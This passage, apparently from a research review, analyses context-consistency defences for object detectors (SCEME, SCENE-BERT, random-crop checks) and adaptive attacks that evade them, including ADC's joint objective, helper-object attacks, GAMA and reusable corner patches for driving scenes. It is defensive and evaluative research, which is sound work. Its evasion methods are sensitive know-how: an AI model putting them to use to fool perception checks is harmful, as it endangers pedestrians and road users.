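Location helps detect all three kinds of attack. When Yin and colleagues scored only the class of the hidden word and ignored its cell, the AUCs on VOC with Faster R-CNN fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for misclassification, from 0.74 to 0.63 for hiding and from 0.88 to 0.84 for appearing attacks. The drop is largest for hiding attacks, perhaps because the position of one object often depends on that of another, as with a rider above a horse.

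### What a check on labels gains and loses

SCENE-BERT's main advantage is that it works with any detector that has the same set of classes. Switching from Faster R-CNN to YOLO required no retraining and changed the AUCs by at most 0.03. SCENE-BERT is also faster than SCEME, since it processes only the detected objects, and it covers all 80 COCO classes, which SCEME did not. Because it uses only the resulting labels, it doesn't matter whether the attacker used stickers or faint noise.

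The same design lets through any attack that produces a plausible list of labels. Yin and colleagues show two such failures. In one, the attack relabels a person next to another person as a horse, and people and horses often appear together. In the other, it relabels a keyboard next to a laptop as a second laptop. They also acknowledge that SCENE-BERT can't detect a bus relabelled as a car. A check that examined the pixels might detect that the "car" has the shape of a bus.

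SCENE-BERT also needs at least two objects in an image. Yin and colleagues left out images with only one, so the AUCs don't cover cases like a lone stop sign on an empty road. SCENE-BERT also doesn't use object size or the detector's confidence, so a boat reported with a confidence of 0.36 becomes the same word as one reported with 0.99.

This restricts an attacker who needs one particular false label more than one who only wants the true label gone. The particular label may not fit the scene, while the second attacker can choose any label that does, and there are usually many. Gairola and colleagues found that only 15.5% of the possible pairs of COCO classes never appear together in the training images. A rule that rejects only those pairs would leave most labels open to an attacker whose victim object has a single neighbour, and nearly all of them if that neighbour is a person. SCENE-BERT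 is stricter because it also gives low scores to rare pairs. But the COCO labels are public, so an attacker could train a similar language model and rank every possible target label before altering the image.

### Whether plausible errors do less harm

Yin and colleagues reply that attacks that fit the context are likely to be less disruptive. They argue that a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car is unlikely to hit it, and that reading a stop sign as a yield sign may not cause an accident, but that mistaking a speed limit sign for a stop sign in the middle of a road could be disastrous. If they are right, SCENE-BERT mainly misses the less disruptive attacks.

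This is partly right, because classes that appear in similar places are often similar things, and a car should avoid hitting a bus for much the same reasons that it should avoid hitting another car. But even the paper's own examples are more dangerous than they seem. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children off, and a system that labels the bus "car" might drive past it. A driver may pass a yield sign without stopping if the road looks clear, so a system that labels a stop sign "yield sign" might skip a required stop.

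Context also doesn't help with some of the most dangerous confusions, such as mistaking a red traffic light for a green one or a speed limit of 30 for one of 80. Either can fit the scene, so even if the detector had separate labels for them, the rest of the scene would provide SCENE-BERT with little basis for choosing between them.

Hiding attacks are the clearest counterexample. Yin and colleagues give removing one person from a group as an example of a change that barely affects the context, and SCENE-BERT's AUC for hiding attacks on COCO is 0.55. Yet failing to detect a pedestrian is one of the most harmful errors a car can make. The harm depends on what the system does with a label, which is hard to predict from how often two classes appear in the same photograph.

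Nobody seems to have tested the claim directly. One test could feed attacked labels into a driving simulator and compare how many collisions result from attacks with high and low consistency scores. Without such a test, the argument is reasonable for swaps between objects that a system treats alike, but weak as a general defence of label-only checks.

### Real photographs with unusual combinations

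SCENE-BERT can also flag an image that nobody has tampered with. Yin and colleagues give the example of a clean photograph in which the object detector finds a cow, a person lying on it, and a boat. A person with a cow is common enough, but cows and boats rarely or never appeared together in the training data, so SCENE-BERT flags the image.

The lowest-score rule makes such alarms more likely in crowded scenes, because one unusual word is enough to trigger them. However, a crowded scene also gives the model more context for predicting each word.

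Yin and colleagues don't measure how often odd combinations in genuine scenes cause false alarms, but counts from COCO give a rough idea. Among the 5,000 validation photographs, Gairola and colleagues found 389, or about 8%, in which some object appears with at least one of the least typical fifth of its partners and none of the most typical fifth. They found the reverse pattern in 3,501. Not all of the 389 would fall below SCENE-BERT's threshold, but odd combinations are clearly not very rare, even in a dataset of ordinary scenes.

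Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring a false alarm rate. They used a small vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to decide whether an object could appear with the others in a picture. Under their lenient instructions, two objects clashed only if they "absolutely cannot appear together". They assumed that every object fit in 2,000 unedited COCO photographs, but the model reported a clash in 11% of them. After training on a mixture of fitting and misfitting objects, it reported a clash in 13%. SCENE-BERT is a different kind of model, so its rate could be higher or lower.

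Yang and colleagues built a practical detector of edited regions that used only size and location. They left out co-occurrence to prevent false positives, because if a picture contains just an apple and a traffic light, either could be the one that doesn't belong. SCENE-BERT has the same difficulty with pairs, though it only has to flag the image, not identify which object is out of place.

Objects that don't fit their scene are common enough in real photographs for researchers to collect them in bulk. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in COCO photographs and asked whether each smaller object would be expected there. They used the objects it rejected, all of which were really in the pictures, to write 1,000 questions. A label-only check that used GPT-5 this way would have raised a false alarm for each rejected object. The researchers don't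 report how many objects they screened, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They also found that models struggle with such objects. For example, GPT-5 identified a mouse in an office but missed a train. In a small trial with 50 questions, they kept the photographs but replaced the objects in the questions with ones that went against the context. Four models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell from between 96 and 100 to around 60. Half of the questions were about plausible objects that were absent, and the replacement objects may also have been harder to see, so the presence of out-of-place objects explains only part of the drop.

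SCENE-BERT can raise fewer false alarms when the detector misses objects that don't suit the scene. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the objects in unedited COCO photographs by how well they suited the type of scene. Five detectors missed between 29% and 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth. A missed object adds no word to the sentence, so if a detector fails to find a boat behind a cow, SCENE-BERT receives an ordinary list and raises no alarm.

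A better detector could therefore make the false alarm problem worse. Gairola and colleagues trained detectors on images with objects pasted into unlikely combinations, then tested them on generated scenes that combine classes never found together in COCO's training images. The average precision of one detector, Co-DINO, rose from 83.3 to 92.1. Detectors have plenty of room to improve, because unusual combinations barely affect people. In an earlier version of the test, people named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects it had never been seen with, while a standard image classifier fell from 98% to 67%. As detectors approach human performance, they will pass more real but unusual combinations on to the context check.

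Other researchers look for out-of-place objects for their own sake, and would count flagging the cow and the boat as a success. Choi, Torralba and Willsky (2012), in *Context Models and Out-of-context Objects*, published a dataset of such objects and showed that physical support, meaning which object rests on which, helps to find them. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) describes a graph network for the same task that combines co-occurrence with relative size and position. A defence against attacks also has to determine whether the object is really there, which it can't do from context.

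SCENE-BERT misses some strange scenes because its language is so simple. *Weakly-supervised learning of visual relations* (2017) introduced UnRel, a set of more than 1,000 web images found with queries such as "person ride giraffe". *CREPE* (2023) uses one of these images, of an elephant standing on a car, as an example. SCENE-BERT could describe it with the same sentence as a picture of an elephant standing behind a car, since both have an elephant in one cell and a car in the cell below. It would then raise no false alarm on the real photograph, but it would also miss an attack that produced the same arrangement.

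Yin and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms with more training data, for instance from ordinary text, and this would probably help. Gairola and colleagues checked the class pairs in their most extreme generated scenes against Objects365, a dataset with 1.7 million training images. Of these pairs, 82.4% never occur in COCO's training images, but only 36.4% never occur in Objects365. So at least 56% of the pairs missing from COCO appear in Objects365, though most of them are still rare there.

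An attacker can use any combination of labels that SCENE-BERT learns to accept. The model gives identical lists identical scores, so if more data teaches it that cows and boats can appear together, it will accept that list whether the picture contains a boat or an attacker has made the detector label a horse as a boat.

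## ADC: one perturbation that fools the detector and passes the check

SCEME and SCENE-BERT did well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Many earlier methods for detecting adversarial examples did too, but they no longer did well against attacks designed specifically to evade them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded each of ten detection methods with adversarial examples that still fooled the classifier, using small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Like SCEME, one of these methods flagged inputs whose internal features were unlike those of training images with the same label. On the digits, they beat it in two phases. They made an ordinary adversarial example, which the method usually caught, then adjusted the pixels further with an added penalty for unusual features. The average distortion rose from 2.05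 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. On the pictures of objects, they didn't need the second phase because 80% of the adversarial examples already had more typical features than the originals.

After that, researchers increasingly tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often with weak ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) at least partly defeated thirteen defences from major conferences, nearly all of which had come with such a test. Their attack reduced one detector's detection rate from a reported 71% to zero. Another defence held up better, with its accuracy under attack falling from 55% to 37% at a false positive rate of 5%.

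### Putting the check into the objective

Yin and colleagues, four of whom had helped to build SCEME, gave it the same treatment in 2021. Their attack, ADC, searches for a single perturbation δ that satisfies the detector and the check together:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{det}}(x+\delta,\,y)+\alpha\sum_i L_{\text{check}}(f_i,\,A_{c_i})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

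The first term is small when the detector gives the victim object the target label and everything else its true label. In the second term, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the context profile of region *i* in the altered image, and *A* is the autoencoder for the region's current label, *c<sub>i</sub>*. *L*<sub>check</sub> is the reconstruction error, which SCEME uses to decide whether to raise an alarm. The weight α sets the importance of lowering this error relative to fooling the detector. Both terms share one perturbation budget, so the attacker can't exceed it to evade the check.

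Yin and colleagues split the problem into three stages instead of minimising this sum directly, for two reasons. First, SCEME picks the autoencoder by label, so the second term can jump whenever a region's label changes during the attack. Second, the autoencoders are separate from the detector, which Yin and colleagues say rules out computing one gradient through both.

Suppose the victim is a horse and the target label is "boat". In the first stage the attacker ignores SCEME and changes pixels until the detector labels the horse a boat. SCEME would probably flag this image. In the second stage the attacker leaves the image alone and adjusts the numbers in the profiles until the autoencoders reconstruct them well. These new profiles don't belong to any image yet, so in the third stage the attacker adjusts the pixels again to make the image produce profiles close to them, while keeping the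 label "boat".

Yin and colleagues used ten rounds for the first stage and only one for each of the last two, with pixel steps of 1. Taken at face value, these settings mean that the part of the attack that deals with SCEME changes each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 255.

Neither reason for splitting the problem seems decisive. The attacker knows from the start which label each region should end up with, and could choose the autoencoders in advance. The second stage computes how the error depends on the profiles, and the third computes how the profiles depend on the pixels, so multiplying the two by the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defence at once where possible, and warn against a loss that can improve without bringing the attack closer to success. ADC's second term has this weakness because SCEME flags an image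 if any one region has a high error, while the attack lowers the sum over all regions, which can fall even if the worst region stays above the threshold. A simpler attack would probably do better than ADC, so ADC's success rates are best read as a minimum for a white-box attacker.

### When a check makes the attack harder

An ordinary attack searches only for an image that fools the detector. Its bypass rate measures how often that image also happens to pass the check, not whether another image within the perturbation budget would both fool the detector and pass.

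A low bypass rate can therefore be misleading. If 20% of ordinary attacks pass a check, an attacker could start again from a different random perturbation and keep the first result that passes. At least one of ten independent tries would pass 89% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). Repeated tries on one photograph are not independent, so the figure would be lower, but an attacker with a copy of the check can make thousands of tries in private.

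The check makes the attack harder only when images that both fool the detector and pass the check are rare or absent within the perturbation budget. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that ensuring there are no such images is nearly as hard as building a robust classifier.

The proof assumes that a classifier with a check is secure for a photograph *x* at budget ε, meaning that *x* passes with the right label and no image within ε of *x* passes with a wrong one. An attacker moves *x* to a new image at most ε/2 away. The defender then searches for any image within ε/2 of the new one that passes the check. At least one exists, because *x* itself qualifies. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so its label must be right. The defender therefore recovers the correct label rather than only detecting the attack.

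A check that is secure at a budget of 10 can therefore be turned, in principle, into a classifier that is robust at a budget of 5. The search would take far too long to run, but Tramèr points out that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness, so such a classifier would still be a breakthrough. At the time, the best classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, kept about 79% accuracy at a budget of 4. Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Later attacks completely broke many of the 14.

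The proof concerns classifiers that give each image one label. The only property of the check it uses is that the check accepts some images and rejects others, so the proof should carry over to a context check and the label of a single victim object. But the theorem assumes an attacker who is satisfied with any wrong label. A check could reliably block one label, such as "speed limit" at a pedestrian crossing, without being secure against such an attacker.

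ADC tests this easier case for the defender, because Yin and colleagues chose one target label at random for each misclassification or appearing attack.

### Results with full knowledge of the check

The tests used all the VOC classes and the 11 COCO classes that SCEME covers. The attacker could change any part of the image, with a perturbation budget of 10. At the threshold used, the check flagged 10% of clean images. Yin and colleagues report how often each attack fools the detector and how often it bypasses the check (the bypass rate). Joint success is the product of these two rates.

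| Dataset and goal | Ordinary attack: fools detector | Passes check | Joint success | ADC: fools detector | Passes check | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, misclassification | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19.3% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80.2% |
| VOC, hiding | 98.6% | 30.1% | 29.7% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| VOC, appearing | 90.5% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 68.2% | 96.4% | 65.7% |
| COCO, misclassification | 93.1% | 11.9% | 11.1% | 86.9% | 83.7% | 72.7% |
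| COCO, hiding | 97.3% | 11.2% | 10.9% | 90.8% | 75.5% | 68.6% |
| COCO, appearing | 78.1% | 19.4% | 15.1% | 66.4% | 86.1% | 57.1% |

For misclassification on VOC, ADC fools the detector about eight percentage points less often, but it is more than four times as likely to both fool the detector and pass the check. On COCO, this combined success rate rises about sixfold for misclassification and hiding.

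At this threshold, SCEME passes 90% of clean images. It passes ADC's misclassified VOC images about as often, at 90.5%, and passes VOC images with an invented object more often than clean ones. An alarm on VOC therefore gives the defender practically no evidence of either attack. On COCO the check is still slightly useful, flagging 16% of the misclassification attacks and 24% of the hiding attacks, compared with 10% of clean images.

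The same comparison helps to show how much SCEME lowers the attacker's success rate. With no check, the ordinary misclassification attack on VOC would succeed 97.0% of the time. Flagging one image in ten at random would cut that to 87.3%. With SCEME in place, ADC succeeds 80.2% of the time, so SCEME accounts for only seven points of the 17-point drop. Calculated this way, SCEME's effect ranges from about 3 points for hiding attacks on VOC to 19 for hiding attacks on COCO.

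The loss of those points matters, but it may not be permanent. Most of the loss on VOC is in the rate of fooling the detector, and an attacker might recover some of it by running the third stage for longer. For example, Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences, one of which had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack, and they cut that to 10% just by using more and larger steps.

### What a stricter limit on false alarms would do

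A false positive rate of 10% favors the defender. Carlini and Wagner suggest that papers report detection at 1%. To reach that rate, Yin and colleagues would have to raise the threshold on the reconstruction error, which would either increase the bypass rate or leave it unchanged.

For ADC's misclassification attacks on VOC, between 90.5% and 100% of the images that fool the detector would also pass the check, which puts joint success between 80.2% and 88.6%. The upper end is more likely because Yin and colleagues found that reconstruction errors had nearly the same distribution for attacked and clean images. If 99% of clean images pass, about 99% of attacked ones should too.

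Ordinary attacks could gain more from a lower false positive rate. In the test of SCEME on altered stop signs, the share of attacks that escaped rose from 7% at a false positive rate of 10% to 26% at a rate of 1%. That test scored regions and this one scores whole images, so the increase may differ in size, but a lower rate would let more attacks escape here too. A working system would therefore be weaker against both kinds of attacker than the table suggests.

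Accepting more false alarms wouldn't help much. When attacked and clean images have the same distribution of errors, a threshold that catches half the attacked images also flags half the clean ones.

### Less knowledge, less room, more objects

The attacker doesn't need the defender's parameters. For the grey-box test, Yin and colleagues trained a surrogate detector and autoencoders on one part of VOC, computed the attacks on those, and tried them on a system trained on another part. The attacks both fooled the detector and passed the check in 81.3% of cases for misclassification, 73.9% for hiding and 65.6% for appearing. Only the hiding attacks did noticeably worse than they had with the defender's parameters, because they fooled the detector 85% of the time instead of 99%.

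Transfer attacks usually succeed less often than this. Tramèr and colleagues observe that the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, and that a shared architecture is not enough to make an attack transfer. Detectors commonly start from the same pretrained image network, which might have made the surrogate and the target more alike than independently trained systems would be. A defender with a different detector, or with a different kind of private training data, might do better than this test implies. An attacker with no access to the check needs other methods.

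In another test, the attacker could change only the pixels inside the victim object's box, which is closer to what someone could do with stickers. ADC fooled the detector in 66.7% of misclassification attempts on VOC, and 88.7% of those passed the consistency check, for a joint success rate of 59.2%. Hiding attacks still succeeded 79.2% of the time, but the success rate of appearing attacks dropped to 32.9%.

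The figures poorly support Yin and colleagues' explanation for the drop, which is that a change to one object is more likely to violate the context. More violations should raise more alarms, but the bypass rate for misclassification fell only from 90.5% to 88.7%. The drop was mainly in the rate of fooling the detector, which an attacker with fewer pixels to change would expect even without a check. There is no ordinary attack under the same restriction for comparison.

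The bypass rate stays steady when the attacker changes only pixels inside the victim's box, and SCEME still passes nearly nine in ten of the images that fool the detector. This supports the suspicion that SCEME depends mostly on the object's own features, which the attacker controls. It also weakens the assumption that a defender can rely on surroundings that an attacker can't alter.

On COCO, ADC's joint success tends to fall as the number of objects in the image rises. Yin and colleagues suspect that the attacker struggles to keep many objects consistent with one another, which would favor context checks. But a crowded image also has more regions that could trigger the check, even without an attack. Comparing attacked and clean images with equal numbers of objects would separate the two explanations.

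ADC sometimes changes the detected scene in ways the attacker didn't specify. In one example, the detector labels a car as a television set and also reports a table where there is only a parking lot. In another, it labels a car as a bicycle and reports a person on top of it. The objective keeps the true labels for everything except the victim, so these additions must come from the pressure to lower the reconstruction error or from chance, and two examples are too few to tell which.

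### Randomising the check

SCEME does the same calculation every time, so an attacker can test perturbations against it beforehand. A defender could make part of the check random, and then even an attacker who knows the method couldn't predict which version will run.

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, had already built such a check for the related task of semantic segmentation, which gives a class label to every pixel of an image. A pixel's label depends heavily on what surrounds it. Their check cuts two overlapping squares from the image at random, each 512 pixels wide and offset from each other by 32 to 64 pixels both horizontally and vertically. It runs the segmentation network on each square and compares the labels where they overlap. The overlapping pixels are identical, so any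 disagreement must come from the different surroundings. The check repeats this for *K* pairs of squares and flags the image if the average agreement is low.

On clean street scenes, the two sets of labels mostly agree. An attack computed for the whole image tends to lose its effect when the check cuts away part of the surroundings, and the loss differs between squares. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs, one pair of squares gave an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 against one of the two attack methods in the main test. With five pairs, the AUC rounded to 1.00 for both methods.

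Xiao and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack that, at every step, draws *K* new random squares and pushes the labels towards the false ones in each square and in the whole image. The attack could change pixel values by a root mean square of about 15, which is more than ADC's budget allows. The AUC stayed close to 1.00 on Cityscapes. With 50 pairs, it was between 0.93 and 1.00 on a second set of driving images. For a check that used no random crops and compared the labels before and after blurring the image, the adaptive attack pushed the AUC as low as 0, which means that the attacked images were more consistent than the clean ones.

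This is a much better showing than SCEME's, and the attack already contains the main idea that has defeated other random defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set it out. A single random draw gives a misleading gradient, but the attacker can average over many draws *t*:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\nabla f(t(x))\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f(t_j(x))$$

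Following this average produces a perturbation that works for most draws, including ones the attacker never tried. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that resized each image at random and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack over a large number of such patterns as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. They also defeated a defence that cropped and rescaled images at random. Neither defence compared one output with another, so the attacker only had to fool the classifier.

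A closer parallel comes from speech recognition. The defence transcribes a recording, then transcribes an opening portion of random length, and raises an alarm if the two don't match. Like the random squares, it tests whether an output stays the same when its surroundings change. In the original tests it seemed to resist adaptive attacks, but some of those attacks had failed even with no limit on the distortion. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that something was wrong with the attacks, since an attacker who can change everything should always succeed. They optimised the recording for the full length and for portions of 25%, 50% and 75% at the same time. This attack succeeded every time, and the median distortion rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

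By that standard, the tests of the random squares leave some doubt. Xiao and colleagues stopped their attacks after about 300 steps, roughly three times what an ordinary attack needed, and did not remove the limit on distortion to see whether the attacks would then succeed. They attribute the check's strength to a very large space of random choices, but a square's position is only two numbers, and nearby squares contain nearly the same picture. They also mention that attacking more squares takes much more computing time, which Athalye and colleagues don't accept as security.

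The false labels in these tests were also extreme. One attack made the network output the outline of Hello Kitty across a street, and another replaced the scene with a different street that had no cars on it. Forcing such a picture on every possible square is hard. An attacker who wants to erase one pedestrian has much less to keep consistent, and the change would barely lower the average agreement.

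Attacks that change one part of an image to alter the labels in another might also pass the check. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, changed small areas of an image, sometimes less than 1% of it, to make the network mislabel cars and pedestrians elsewhere in the scene. Networks that used more of the surrounding context were more accurate on clean images but easier to attack in this way. The two random squares that the check compares share at least three quarters of their area, so a small patch would usually fall inside both or outside both. The network would then tend to make the same mistake in both squares or label both correctly, and in either case the labels would agree.

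Randomness might also work better here than it did for speech. The most effective of the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner broke switched off parts of the network at random and flagged inputs whose predictions varied. Beating it on the pictures of objects took about five times the usual distortion, although people still couldn't see the change. Carlini and Wagner think this is because the attacker doesn't know which version of the network will run and has to find a perturbation that works on all of them, which is about as hard as a transfer attack. They suggest that a random defence might succeed if someone could stop attacks from transferring. Xiao and colleagues found that attacks on segmentation networks hardly transfer, even between copies of one design trained from different starting points.

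It isn't clear whether anyone outside the original group has seriously tried to break the random squares, and Yin and colleagues tested ADC only against SCEME, which has no random part. Adding one could raise the distortion ADC needs by almost any amount. If the increase were about 12%, as in the speech example, a budget of 10 would become 11 and nobody would notice. If the distortion rose fivefold, the budget would be 50 and the perturbation would probably be visible. These estimates are rough because the experiments measure distortion in different ways. The defender would also need more computation, since 50 pairs of squares mean running the network 100 times on every image. Five pairs did nearly as well in the published tests and need only ten runs.

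## Helper objects: altering neighbouring objects to support a false label

Detectors depend on context even without an added check, and Cai and colleagues (2021) tried to exploit this. Besides the target object, their attack alters other objects in the picture, which they call helpers, so that the surroundings support the false label.

In one example, an attacker wants a detector to label a bird as a table. The attack also changes a second bird's label to chair, and can make the detector report another chair where there is no object.

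### How the attack chooses helpers

The attacker starts by compiling statistics from labelled photographs. If *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of times classes *i* and *j* appear together, then

$$p(c_j\mid c_i)=\frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

is the share of class *i*'s companions that belong to class *j*. For tables, the share of chairs is 0.46. The attacker also records how far apart the two objects usually are and how big they are, as fractions of the image's diagonal. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, the diagonal is 625 pixels, so a typical distance of 0.2 means 125 pixels.

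The attacker draws each helper's label at random, weighted by how often each class appears with the target label, so a helper for a false table is labelled a chair nearly half the time. Because the draws are independent, each helper should suit the table, but two helpers may not suit each other. The attacker first uses objects already in the picture as helpers. If more are needed, the attacker invents them at the average distance and size for that pair of classes.

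Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the victim detector's output but not its parameters. The attacker computes the perturbation on two surrogates, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. The first attempt uses no helpers. If the victim detector doesn't return the target label, the attacker adds one helper to the plan, computes a new perturbation and tries again, with up to five helpers. This took two to six queries in the experiments, while attacks that estimate a gradient from queries alone often need hundreds or thousands.

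### Three conditions on eight detectors

Cai and colleagues attacked 500 images from VOC and 500 from COCO. For each victim object, they chose a random target label from the classes absent from the image, so the false label often wouldn't have fitted the original scene. An attack counted as a success only if a box with the target label overlapped the victim object by more than 0.3 (shared area divided by combined area), but the true label didn't have to disappear.

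They compared three conditions: altering only the victim object, adding helpers with random labels and locations, and adding helpers chosen using the statistics. The table gives the success rates in per cent for a perturbation budget of 10. The attacker has full knowledge of the two surrogates and no knowledge of the other six detectors.

| Detector | VOC: victim only | VOC: random helpers | VOC: chosen helpers | COCO: victim only | COCO: random helpers | COCO: chosen helpers |
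|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | 40.0 | 52.4 | 55.8 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| YOLOv3 (surrogate) | 53.8 | 69.2 | 75.6 | 32.2 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| RetinaNet | 13.8 | 19.4 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Libra R-CNN | 9.2 | 17.4 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| FoveaBox | 22.2 | 31.6 | 33.6 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| FreeAnchor | 27.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| DETR | 9.6 | 17.4 | 20.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
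| Deformable DETR | 23.2 | 36.8 | 39.2 | 19.0 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

Most of the gain comes from altering other objects, even without knowing which objects go together. On RetinaNet with VOC images, the attack succeeded on 69 images with no helpers, 97 with random helpers and 113 with chosen helpers, so random helpers account for 28 of the 44 extra successes. Cai and colleagues also tried budgets of 20 and 30. Averaged over the six unknown detectors, both datasets and all three budgets, the success rates are 22.0% with no helpers, 31.0% with random helpers and 34.8% with chosen helpers, so random helpers account for about 70% of the improvement.

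The remaining four points are probably a real effect of context. A difference of 16 images on one detector could be chance, but chosen helpers beat random ones in 34 of the 36 comparisons on unknown detectors. (The comparisons share images, so they aren't 36 independent tests.)

It isn't obvious why random helpers work. They may remove evidence for the true label. A horse is easier to recognise under a rider, so relabelling the rider as a sofa may weaken the evidence for "horse" even though a sofa doesn't suggest the false label, "boat". Another possible explanation is that the attacker with helpers had more attempts.

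### Whether the attacker had equal attempts

The sequence begins with a victim-only attack and stops at the first success, so its success rate can't be lower than that attack's. Any later attempt that works by luck raises the rate, even if altering the helper objects has no effect.

Cai and colleagues describe the random condition as sequential too, so it presumably had as many attempts as the condition with chosen helpers. They don't mention repeated attempts for the victim-only condition. If it had only one attempt, the comparison with the other two conditions isn't fair.

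A few extra attempts could produce the whole gain. By the same calculation as for repeated attempts against SCEME, an attack that succeeds 13.8% of the time on RetinaNet would reach 19.4% after about 1.5 independent attempts and 22.6% after about 1.7. Real attempts add less than independent ones, but an attacker using helpers gets up to five extra attempts.

A fair control would give the victim-only attack six attempts from different starting perturbations. Success rates rise quickly with the first few helpers and level off at four or five, but both explanations predict this, so the rates don't show which is right. The comparison between random and chosen helpers is more trustworthy, and by that measure context adds about four percentage points.

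### Learning context from public data

An attacker needs statistics on which objects appear together, but may not need the defender's own. Cai and colleagues compared the co-occurrence tables of VOC and COCO for the 20 classes the datasets share. The average correlation between corresponding rows was 0.90, and the researchers conclude that an attacker could use either table for either dataset.

The figure may overstate the similarity. People appear with almost everything, and a single large entry can dominate a correlation. If "person" made up half of a row in both tables, and the other 19 entries had a standard deviation of 0.03 but were unrelated between the tables, the correlation would still be about 0.93. VOC and COCO also both contain everyday photographs, so the result is weak evidence about, for example, a defender with private images from a factory.

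Other evidence, though, suggests that keeping the defender's training data secret would not hide much about ordinary scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues ran one detector over a public collection of scene photographs to estimate which objects suit which types of place. Their estimates correlated at 0.68 to 0.78 with those from five other detectors.

Poor statistics also weaken the attack only slightly when there is no explicit consistency check, because even random helpers provide most of the benefit. A random helper may trigger such a check, so the choice of helpers matters more in the later zero-query attacks.

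### GAMA: training one network to attack many scenes

*GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea of public context with CLIP, a freely available model trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions. It trains a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for any picture in one pass, instead of optimising each image separately.

Before training, they write short captions such as "a photo depicts car and bicycle" for every pair of classes that occurs together in the training data. For a picture of a sofa and a bottle, CLIP then picks out the caption that matches worst from a random selection. Part of the training loss is

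$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{txt}}=\frac{1}{K}\left(\|\hat z-\rho\|_2^2+\left[\alpha-\|\hat z-z\|_2\right]_+\right)$$

Here *z* and *ẑ* are a surrogate classifier's features for the clean and altered pictures, each a list of *K* numbers, and ρ is CLIP's representation of the mismatched caption. The first term pulls the altered picture towards the caption. The second is positive only while the altered picture is within distance α of the clean one, so it pushes the two apart until they are that far apart. Other terms push the altered picture away from CLIP's representation of the clean image and from the surrogate's original features.

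GAMA's perturbations transfer well to detectors, although no detector was used to train the generator. With VOC training images, a classifier as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10, GAMA lowered mean average precision on COCO from 58.2 to 17.2 for Faster R-CNN, from 55.4 to 13.8 for RetinaNet, from 60.7 to 8.0 for DETR and from 63.3 to 9.5 for Deformable DETR. The average across the four was 12.1, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier generator using the same surrogate.

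These numbers aren't comparable with the success rates for helpers, because GAMA only has to make the detections wrong, while Cai and colleagues needed a specific label on a specific object. Aich and colleagues found that removing the whole caption term weakens the attack, but this doesn't show whether captions with plausible pairs work better than captions with arbitrary ones.

GAMA also got the best score of five attacks tested against a simple co-occurrence check. The score combines the misclassification rate with the share of label pairs across all the altered images that also occur in the original data. Each pair of classes counts once, however many images contain it, so the score doesn't measure how often individual images bypass the check.

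*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) extends the same approach to vehicles that share sensor data. The attacker suppresses some true detections, invents plausible objects and preserves enough agreement to pass for an honest participant.

### Patches that touch no object of interest

Helper attacks perturb the whole image, including the victim object, so they can't show how much an attacker could achieve by changing only the surroundings. Saha and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 with a corner patch, which is a better test because the patch never overlaps an object of the class under attack.

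An attacker can reuse one patch across many images. Saha and colleagues trained one patch per class on half of their VOC images and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the attacked class fell from 76.9 to 56.2, about as much as with a patch made for each image. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, average precision fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for pedestrians. They added the patches digitally, but suggest that an attacker could print one and put it on a wall or a bumper.

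Those patches hide objects, but it is harder to make a detector assign a particular false label from a distance. When Saha and colleagues optimised a patch to make YOLOv2 give every object in a picture the same false label, mean average precision measured against the false labels rose from 0 to only 18.6.

Detectors built on attention, a mechanism that combines information from across the image, have a similar weakness. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) made a patch that draws DETR's attention to a single spot, so DETR misses the remaining objects.

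### Training a detector to use less context

Saha and colleagues' main defence makes each detection depend less on pixels outside its own box. During training, they measure how sensitive the confidence *y<sup>c</sup>* of a detection is to each position (*i*, *j*) in an intermediate layer *A* with several channels *k*:

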